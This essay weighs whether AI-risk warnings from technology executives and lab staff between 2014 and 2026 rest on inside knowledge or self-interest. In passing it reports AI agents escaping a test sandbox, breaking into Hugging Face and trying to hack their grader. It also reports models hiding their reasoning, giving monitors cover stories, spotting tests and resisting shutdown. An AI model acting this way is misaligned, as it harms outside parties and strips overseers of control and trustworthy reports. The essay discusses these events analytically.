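# Warnings about AI from wealthy technologists: inside knowledge or self-interest

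## Who is warning, and the questions their warnings raise

Since about 2014, founders, executives, investors and employees of technology companies have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could cause catastrophic harm, including human extinction. Many of them own shares in the companies that build the systems they warn about. They are mostly concerned about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to build. The best known of these companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

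Listeners disagree about what to make of these warnings. Some reason that people inside the laboratories have seen systems the public has not, so the public can learn something from their alarm. Others see a conflict of interest, because the speakers stand to gain or lose by what listeners believe, and hear the warnings as advertising or an attempt to steer regulation. Still others think the worry is honest but rests on arguments and events that anyone can look up.

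Two mathematicians with no product to sell voiced this fear before the AI industry existed. According to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans, and Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people would be unable to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives.

### From 2014 to the summer of 2026

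The modern run of warnings began with Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. In October 2014 Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, told an audience at MIT that AI was probably the biggest threat to humanity's existence. He later cited his exposure to the most advanced systems as grounds for concern. In December 2014 Hawking, a physicist who was neither a technologist nor an AI researcher, told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. In January 2015 Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that he was worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. At the end of 2015 Musk and the investor Sam Altman were among the founders of OpenAI, which they presented as a safer way to develop the technology.

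Warnings multiplied after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Musk signed it, as did Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Musk had incorporated his own AI company that month. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

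In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Gates. It included no specific action or deadline, which probably helps explain why so many competitors could agree to it.

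*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several individual departures that followed a similar path. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, and put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%. A year later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led safety research there, resigned. Leike wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In June 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a joint letter about the dangers of advanced AI. *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported the letter as an accusation of concealment. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

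In January 2026, two of the chief executives discussed slowing AI development at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good "so that we can get this right societally", and Amodei agreed, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. By mid-July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had each published a long argument for regulating frontier AI, the first time all three had done so in writing, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a different position. He argued on 24 July that openly available models give developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes him rallying Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting such models.

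Also in July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. About a week later, Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models. Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, 1,134 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, if necessary. They particularly feared recursive self-improvement, in which AI models are used to build more capable successors, which then do the same. They saw a real risk of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic.

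### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making such a decision alone.

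Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested (became his to keep), and that he still held equity in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would do to the company in future.

Coxon's post spread far more widely than the earlier resignation posts. Leike's had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's roughly 1 million in its first two days. Coxon's had passed 150 million by 10 September, according to *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026). One person can account for several views, so reports that the post reached 150 million people overstate its audience. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who had long stressed the need to beat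 China in AI, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause development.

Coxon's account gained some of its force from the support of three Anthropic safety researchers, Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton. Hubinger leads alignment science at the company, the research into making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. He replied publicly that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His estimate is a judgement, not based on any experiment or formal model, and ABC11 notes that no widely accepted estimate exists.

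On Saturday 12 September, four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean holding back gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, not halting training. Amodei gives two reasons for a change of mind over the preceding months.

One of Amodei's concerns is recursive self-improvement. Amodei writes that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, and that unchecked progress of this kind could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Another concern is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that act on their own over many steps) attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed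 individual members for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, which Amodei attributes to the swarm's limited ability, arguing that a more capable swarm with the same bad tendencies could have been catastrophic. Within 6 to 12 months, Amodei warns, such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei is worried that agents could gain this ability but does not predict that they will use it.

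Amodei also explains why slowing down seemed pointless in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying them for signs of danger would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the relevant failures, so researchers can learn from studying them. Amodei believes the risk could fall greatly if slowing down bought even one or two extra years.

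The plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and governments should require its competitors to do the same. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down by themselves only as far as US companies' lead over Chinese ones allows.

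The essay appeared at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and other AI leaders responded the same day, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). At 11 a.m. Musk, whose company SpaceX now includes the AI developer formerly called xAI, quoted the essay with the words "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Berkowitz describes Musk as having stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk signed the 2023 pause letter.

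Objections came the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei was making a case to stop open source and concentrate power with Anthropic. David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, the episode would prove to be either an election-season ploy or a bid for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated companies at the public's expense.

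### Four questions

People who argue about these events often treat four questions as one: whether the speaker is sincere, whether the speaker knows something others do not, whether the speaker benefits from the warning, and whether the warning is true. Answering one of these questions does not settle the other three.

In a much-quoted line of his post, Coxon wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that at least Hubinger believes this, but it is much weaker evidence about AI itself. A person can also sincerely hold this belief without any special information. When Booth (2026), in *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, asked what he had seen that made him leave, Coxon said there had been no single breakthrough. He had concluded that things were speeding up and were not under control,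 and he cited two public sources of evidence, the laboratories' announced results in mathematics and the Hugging Face incident. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* adds that Coxon acknowledged revealing no secrets about what the industry's leaders believe. He may have seen more than he felt free to describe.

The laboratories do have knowledge that the public lacks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* points out that their staff work with unreleased models weeks before anyone else sees them, and with early training data on future models months ahead. But this access does not guarantee good judgment. Hinton said on leaving Google that he had previously thought general AI was decades away and now expected it sooner. He had held the earlier view while working at one of the leading companies, and the two estimates cannot both be right.

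A warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to profit, just as a roofer who would be paid to fix a leak may be right that the roof leaks. If Palihapitiya is right that Amodei's proposals would favour Anthropic, the proposals deserve close scrutiny, but that doesn't settle what a swarm of agents could do to the internet. The interests are also harder to judge than either side tends to admit. Anthropic is a major customer for Musk's data centers, and it isn't obvious how that should have influenced him. Altman's endorsement came out on the same day as an interview in which he said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Reassurance can be profitable too. Huang, who argued for open models, runs a company that sells the chips on which AI models run.

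Whether the warnings are true has to be judged one at a time. The signers of the 2023 statement agreed to little more than that extinction from AI is possible and deserves attention. Hubinger gave a probability and a period, but human survival until 2036 would barely count against him, since his estimate of just above 10% already makes survival the likelier outcome. Amodei's worry about the internet has a nearer date, between March and September 2027, but it is harder to check because agents would need both the ability and the inclination before anyone saw a result. A person could also fully accept the danger and still reject the remedy, for instance because they believe China would not slow down.

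A warning can be true even if the person giving it doesn't believe it, as when a publicist repeats it to make a product sound powerful. A warning can also spread widely for reasons unrelated to its truth. Lichtenberg applies Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade" to the Coxon episode. In such a cascade, a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it, which can happen as easily with true claims as with false ones. Coxon's post appeared after a summer of escaped models and during strong public opposition to data centers, and he attributed its success mainly to timing. Leike's similar complaint in 2024 got about a twenty-fifth as many views, but the difference in audience is no reason to think Coxon's version is better supported.

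## The case that the warners know something the public does not

A warning could be more credible if the person giving it knows something listeners don't, but not just because it reaches a large audience. Elon Musk claimed to have such knowledge in 2014, and staff at AI laboratories have made similar claims since.

### Appeals to access, from 2014 to 2026

In November 2014 a comment by Musk appeared on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas. He wrote that AI was advancing at close to an exponential pace and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had "no idea how fast". Musk had invested in DeepMind before Google bought it earlier that year. He warned of a risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most, a deadline that has since passed. The comment soon disappeared from the site. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns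 of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that Musk's spokespeople confirmed he had written it, but said he had meant to email it privately to Edge's founder, John Brockman. If so, he was not writing for the public, which makes a publicity motive less likely but doesn't show how much he had seen of DeepMind's work.

In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked at the time whether Musk's estimate contained new data, meaning something at DeepMind more worrying than what people already knew from other sources. The reply named Neural Turing Machines and deep reinforcement learning, two lines of research DeepMind had already published. Someone else objected that sitting in on demonstrations and chatting with chief executives did not make Musk an expert.

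Musk repeated the appeal openly in July 2017, before a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017) reports that he told them he had access to "the very most cutting edge AI" and that people should be really concerned. His main example was a hypothetical AI that might start a war by spreading fake news and sending messages from spoofed email accounts. Listeners could follow that reasoning without seeing a secret system. Musk also proposed that the government begin by gaining "insight" into the state of research. According to KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors*, he predicted that "once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid".

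Laboratory staff made a more careful claim in their June 2024 letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The thirteen signers, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments and none to share it with civil society, and the signers did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

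The signers did not describe any particular hidden system or alarming test, perhaps because they feared the consequences. Six of them withheld their names, and the letter complains of broad confidentiality agreements. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study from a group that supports AI whistleblowers, traces the letter to news of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, one of which Kokotajlo had refused to sign. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, was disappointed that the signers concentrated on legal protection instead of the substantive dangers. An outsider can't tell from the letter whether a signer is keeping an alarming secret. The undisclosed information also covers the systems' limitations, so some of it could be reassuring.

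In the same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who later started a hedge fund, made what sounds like the boldest claim to special knowledge. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that perhaps "a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was coming. The title was already a technical term for a model's awareness of its own circumstances, but Fortune (2025) explains that Aschenbrenner used it to mean recognizing how soon artificial general intelligence (AI roughly as capable as a person across most intellectual work) might arrive.

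Yet Aschenbrenner attributed the essay's contents to public information, general knowledge of the field, personal ideas and San Francisco gossip. The central calculation is a simple extrapolation. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing roughly threefold a year, and better algorithms contributed a similar gain, so "effective compute" grew about tenfold a year. Aschenbrenner projected those trends forward, allowed for further gains from turning chatbots into agents, and found it "strikingly plausible" that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Situational awareness "isn't actually that hard", Aschenbrenner wrote, for someone who looks at the trends. Apart from the gossip, the few hundred people had mostly reached a conclusion that others could have reached too.

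The strongest current version of the case is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published in November 2026, which cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the companies' unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones, and many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and some hid their reasoning or produced a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Unlike Musk, these sources tied their fear to specific behaviour. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Neither company's response contradicted the sources; an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety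 requirements that could slow releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the hardest safety work was still ahead.

### The argument in four steps

Put together, these appeals amount to the following argument:

1. AI laboratories have systems and results that outsiders have not seen.
2. The people giving the warnings have seen them.
3. Seeing them made these people more worried.
4. Their worry is therefore evidence of danger for everyone else.

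The first two steps are factual. Few people dispute that unreleased systems exist, and Mills points out that one produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and that others were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. The speakers differ, however, in how much they have seen of these systems. Coxon had worked on the models himself. Musk was an investor in 2014, and investors usually see demonstrations and reports but don't run the experiments. Hawking did not work at an AI laboratory. Former employees know what the laboratory had when they left, but that knowledge can be out of date within months.

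The third, psychological step is harder to establish, because many of the speakers were worried before they saw anything secret. By the time of the Edge comment, Musk had already mentioned on Twitter the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues for the danger without relying on inside information. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, suspects something similar of laboratory staff. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that many people in AI safety have an agenda, meaning effective altruism, a philosophical movement that focuses heavily on the risks of AI. Forlini adds that many of Anthropic's founding staff are known to be sympathetic to the movement's ideas, though Dario Amodei has denied being an adherent. LeCun's language about the movement ("super toxic") is intemperate, but he has a reasonable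 point. If people join a laboratory because AI frightens them, their fear three years later is weak evidence about what they found there.

A change of mind like Hinton's is better evidence, and so is surprise. Mills's sources say that recent breakthroughs shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Many people at those companies already expected fast progress, so any results that surprised them probably went beyond what public trends suggested. However, researchers could be shocked by how capable a model is without learning anything new about whether it would harm anyone.

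The last step is an inference, and it depends on whether the insiders' expertise covers what they fear. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI companies, grants that Coxon was in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think. He rejects the rest of Coxon's testimony because extinction by machines would involve something like a war between them and humanity, and he sees no sign that the people predicting it know how wars work. This objection seems right but incomplete. Building a model teaches someone much more about what the model can do than about how governments, armies and power companies would respond to it. But someone who knows that a model evades its monitors has a relevant fact that a military historian lacks.

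Inside access doesn't seem to let people calculate the odds of extinction either. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement. She told Fortune (2026) that the likelihood of extinction was "not zero" and that anything beyond that was a guess. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% may be a better guess than an outsider's, but nobody has shown how to derive it from a test result.

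Some people give weight to how many insiders agree. Axios' *What if they're right?* counted at least 10 people who had quit the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, and argued that one or two would have been easy to dismiss. Ten departures are harder to put down to personal eccentricity, but these people came from a small group of companies, where they could have read the same internal results and talked to one another, so they may not have reached their views independently. Coxon has also claimed that agreement among insiders is wider than their public statements suggest. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and express fear in private, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

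### Three kinds of inside knowledge

The phrase "they have seen something" can refer to an unreleased system, an unpublished trend or test result, or practical familiarity with AI. How much an outsider should defer to a warner depends on which of these the warner has.

Most people imagine that the warners' inside knowledge comes from seeing an unreleased system. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) refers to this kind of knowledge when it describes Coxon as one of several people who have "seen AI's peak capabilities up close". Outsiders can't examine such a system, so they have to rely on the speaker or on someone else with access. In the past, the company usually went on to release the model, and everyone could then judge whether the alarm had been reasonable. That may not continue. Mills's sources describe a debate about keeping the strongest models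 inside the companies for good, in which case outsiders might never be able to judge for themselves.

A trend or test result is easier to share, because a company can show it to a regulator without handing over the model. Musk's remark about a nearly exponential pace and the reports of models giving their monitors false explanations are both claims of this kind. The Right to Warn signers were mostly asking for this sort of information to get out. Someone who claims to have a result can state it in a sentence or two, so it is fair to expect specifics. Their silence means little if a confidentiality agreement binds them, but if they are free to speak and still offer only general dread, listeners may reasonably suspect that there is no specific result.

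People who use a technology all day gain a practical familiarity with it. Coxon told Axios that models' ability to recognise when they are being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, tries to measure how far this experience separates laboratory staff from customers. One research run at Anthropic produced about 31 million tokens (words and pieces of words) in 36 hours. A customer who used a $200-a-month subscription to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time, and a typical subscriber uses far less.

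Parekh calculates that 31 million tokens would cost about $1,250 at the prices the companies charge for their best public models. The Anthropic run used an unreleased model, so an outsider could not have reproduced it exactly. But a university department or a newspaper could afford the same amount of work from a public model, and would probably learn much of what the staff know about how these systems behave over a long task. If heavy use is what makes people worried, outsiders can use the models heavily themselves and see whether they become worried too.

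### The equal-access objection

Many people who have seen the most advanced AI have not been afraid of it, which counts against the idea that seeing it makes people afraid. A week after Musk's speech to the governors, Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Facebook ran one of the leading AI laboratories, said in a live broadcast that he did not understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" and called it "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about this and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*.

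The people Musk had named in 2014 did not share his timetable either. Two months after his Edge comment, DeepMind's three founders rejected the idea that human-level AI might be just around the corner ("It's not") in a piece for the same website, *General Purpose Learning Machines* (Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman, 2015). They expected the remaining problems to occupy a generation of researchers. Hassabis said in a lecture that year that human-level AI was "many decades away", though he wanted the debate to start immediately, according to Royal Television Society's *Will smart machines out-create us?* In June, Suleyman called existential risk "a real distraction", as Business Insider's *Google* reported, and in 2023 he was still calling it a "completely bonkers distraction", according to Confino (2023), in *AI's existential threat is a 'completely bonkers distraction'*. The founders knew DeepMind's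 work far better than Musk did. They agreed with him that safety was a serious subject and disagreed mainly about timing, on which Musk had claimed privileged knowledge.

LeCun still objects. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and is the only one of the three not deeply concerned. In October 2026 he told Forlini that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He considered incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in "totally preventable", because the agents had done what they were asked and the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed".

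Musk's answer to Zuckerberg was poor. SiliconANGLE's *Elon vs. Mark* (2017) notes that he did not explain how Zuckerberg's understanding was limited. If the only sign of limited understanding is that a person isn't worried, then no calm insider could count against the argument. Musk would have done better to describe, at least in outline, something he had seen and Zuckerberg had not, or to point to a specific mistake in Zuckerberg's reasoning. He could also have proposed a measure of understanding that didn't depend on the conclusion, such as who had better predicted what the next systems would do. Zuckerberg's case was not much stronger, because he talked about safer cars and better medical diagnosis, which AI could bring whether or not it is also dangerous.

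LeCun makes Musk's mistake in reverse when he calls Amodei "deluded" and "crazy". His complaint about the sandboxes is much more useful, because investigators can check what instructions the agents had and how they got out. Amodei says the swarm attacked targets that nobody had asked it to attack. His account differs from LeCun's on this point, and the records of the incident should help to settle it.

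This disagreement weakens the argument from access. If access were enough to make people worry, people with similar access would hold similar views. They do not, so something else must also affect who becomes afraid, perhaps temperament, earlier reading or financial interest. A listener therefore learns less about AI from hearing one frightened insider.

Disagreement among insiders does not refute the argument, partly because they seldom had equal access. In 2017, Facebook's researchers were building programs to recognise voices and faces, and someone could be calm about those but alarmed by an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. LeCun has left Meta for his own company, AMI Labs, and has no evident access to the unreleased models that frighten Mills's sources. Hassabis, who has had as much access as anyone throughout, said "many decades away" in 2015, but signed the extinction statement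 in 2023 and supported a slower pace in 2026.

Musk's suggestion to the governors points to a better test than comparing executives who had already made up their minds. If people with no settled view got the same access as laboratory staff, researchers could record their views beforehand and see whether they came out more afraid.

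## The case that the warnings serve the people who give them

Financial interest might explain better than inside knowledge why some insiders warn about AI and others don't. Critics of the AI companies describe four ways a warning could benefit the person who gives it. It could make a product sound powerful, lead to rules that competitors can't afford to follow, draw attention away from harm that AI already does, or persuade legislators to pass a mild law before they consider a harsh one. A speaker could benefit in any of these ways without lying, and perhaps without noticing.

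### Danger as a sales pitch

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technology in history, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. A customer who believes the warning will also believe that AI "can surely handle some work emails". Serazio thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it, and accepts that the risks may also be real.

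Warnings about AI may impress investors as well as customers. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, writes that stories of AI agents escaping attract press coverage and impress potential investors. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who teaches AI and invests in it, made a similar point in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, an autumn 2024 letter to readers of The Batch. He added that frightening statements are an easy way to get attention and let a company present its own product as the safe alternative to everyone else's. Ng also described how people can become more alarmist without planning to. A mild warning brings praise, a stronger one brings more, and after a while the speaker feels bound to stay consistent.

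Lee Vinsel, who studies technology at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He meant mainly outside critics who accept a company's inflated account of its technology and object only to the consequences. Richard Seymour applies the word to insiders in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), though he doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say. He argues that researchers start by using "goals" as shorthand for regular behaviour they have observed in a model, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that can generate further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. If he is right, the warnings exaggerate the product even when nobody is trying to advertise it. But a program that resists being switched off is a problem whether or not it has anything like a purpose. Seymour's argument is also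 about how AI works, so evidence about who owns shares can't settle it.

The inference from danger to usefulness is also weaker than it sounds. An AI that could help someone make a pathogen might be bad at bookkeeping, and an agent that ignores its instructions is dangerous partly because nobody can rely on it. The warning might still work as a sales pitch, which only has to persuade. A direct test would compare what customers and investors will pay with and without the warning. Serazio's own research offers an indirect test. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, and the ones he describes show AI organising book clubs, writing children's fan letters and handling eulogies. The companies seem to prefer reassurance when they pay to reach customers.

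Fear may work on some buyers and not others. *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), a post on the marketing blog The State of AI, argues that danger appeals to buyers who want to feel like early adopters but repels procurement officers, who could be fired for choosing a reckless supplier. The post also says the computer scientist Cal Newport has reported that some investors are privately asking founders to stop terrifying customers. This is second-hand, and the investors are anonymous. If it's accurate, some investors in these companies think the warnings hurt sales.

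Newport calls the warnings "doom trolling". In June 2026, after Anthropic published a report about AI that improves itself, he asked readers in *Dear AI Companies* to imagine Ford announcing that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. He argues that companies that believe their own warnings should stop building AI immediately, and that companies that don't believe them are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. The comparison is incomplete, because Ford could protect its customers by recalling the trucks, but Anthropic couldn't protect anyone from a competitor's AI by closing down. That is a convenient excuse for a company that wants to keep building, but it means someone can believe the warning and keep building without contradiction.

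### Rules that keep competitors out

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects all of these charges and considers regulatory capture the most popular of them. The capture charge depends on fixed costs. If a law required a $10 million safety audit for every new model, a company with annual revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1% of that on the audit, while a start-up with $5 million in the bank could not release a model. A rule might also require developers to monitor how people use a model or to withdraw it after an accident, and developers of open models can't do either once thousands of strangers have downloaded copies.

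Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly".

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described the politics of such rules as "bootleggers and Baptists". Some American states and towns banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought Sunday drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the ban closed their legal competitors one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had good reason to back the same politicians quietly. The two groups did not have to conspire or even meet. They did care about different details, since a bootlegger benefits from a ban on selling alcohol but would be ruined by an effective ban on drinking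 it. Such details are often the best clue to who is shaping a law.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the model to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government protected a small cartel of approved AI suppliers from start-ups and open models. Andreessen expected the bootleggers to win, as he thought they usually do. In his letter, Ng makes the bootlegger half of the argument without using the term. He writes that companies training large models have pushed governments to place heavy burdens on competitors, including developers of open models, and that a smaller group could profit by selling compliance services.

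David Sacks went further than either of them, suggesting that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). But Coxon left before his Anthropic equity vested, which would be strange if he was being rewarded for taking part.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies instead of a system of official approval, and notes that the European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December 2026. Under liability, a company can release what it likes but pays if the product hurts someone. Newcomers don't need a permit, so established companies lose much of their opportunity to profit from regulation. However, liability works badly for the largest harms, because a bankrupt company can't pay for a national disaster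 and nobody could sue after an extinction. People who think such disasters are likely will therefore want rules that apply before release, which skeptics will see mostly as a barrier.

If companies were warning about AI to keep competitors out, we would expect them to support laws that are expensive for newcomers and oppose exemptions for small developers. The best-known American test, California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024, is ambiguous. The bill would have placed safety duties mainly on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta strongly opposed it, according to Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Their opposition shows that these companies don't welcome every safety law. But companies trying to keep competitors out would have opposed this bill too, because most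 of its costs fell on large companies and it spared most small ones. Support for a licence that every developer had to buy would be much stronger evidence of capture.

The warnings could also harm competition without any such motive. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is driving decisions that make AI more consolidated and less transparent. People who sincerely believe the warnings could help create an oligopoly, so even those who accept the danger have reason to check who could comply with the rules they propose.

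### Distraction from present harms

Most industries under suspicion have played down the danger of their products. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) describes a meeting of cigarette executives at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more evidence instead of directly fighting the scientific findings against smoking, and "more research is needed" became their standard answer. Other industries copied this strategy. Even nuclear power companies, whose product can clearly cause a catastrophe, have always minimised the risk or the likely damage.

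AI executives, by contrast, announce that their products could wipe out civilisation. Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, which monitors automated decision-making, thinks this serves the same purpose as the tobacco companies' doubt. By early 2023 politicians were discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. Talk of a vast future danger made those problems look small, and let the companies argue that only they could control what they had made. He thinks executives probably saw that the story worked and kept telling it, without needing a secret meeting to agree on it.

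Other critics say the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), describes the companies as saying "look over here" so that people overlook environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) objects that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centers and the use of AI in war.

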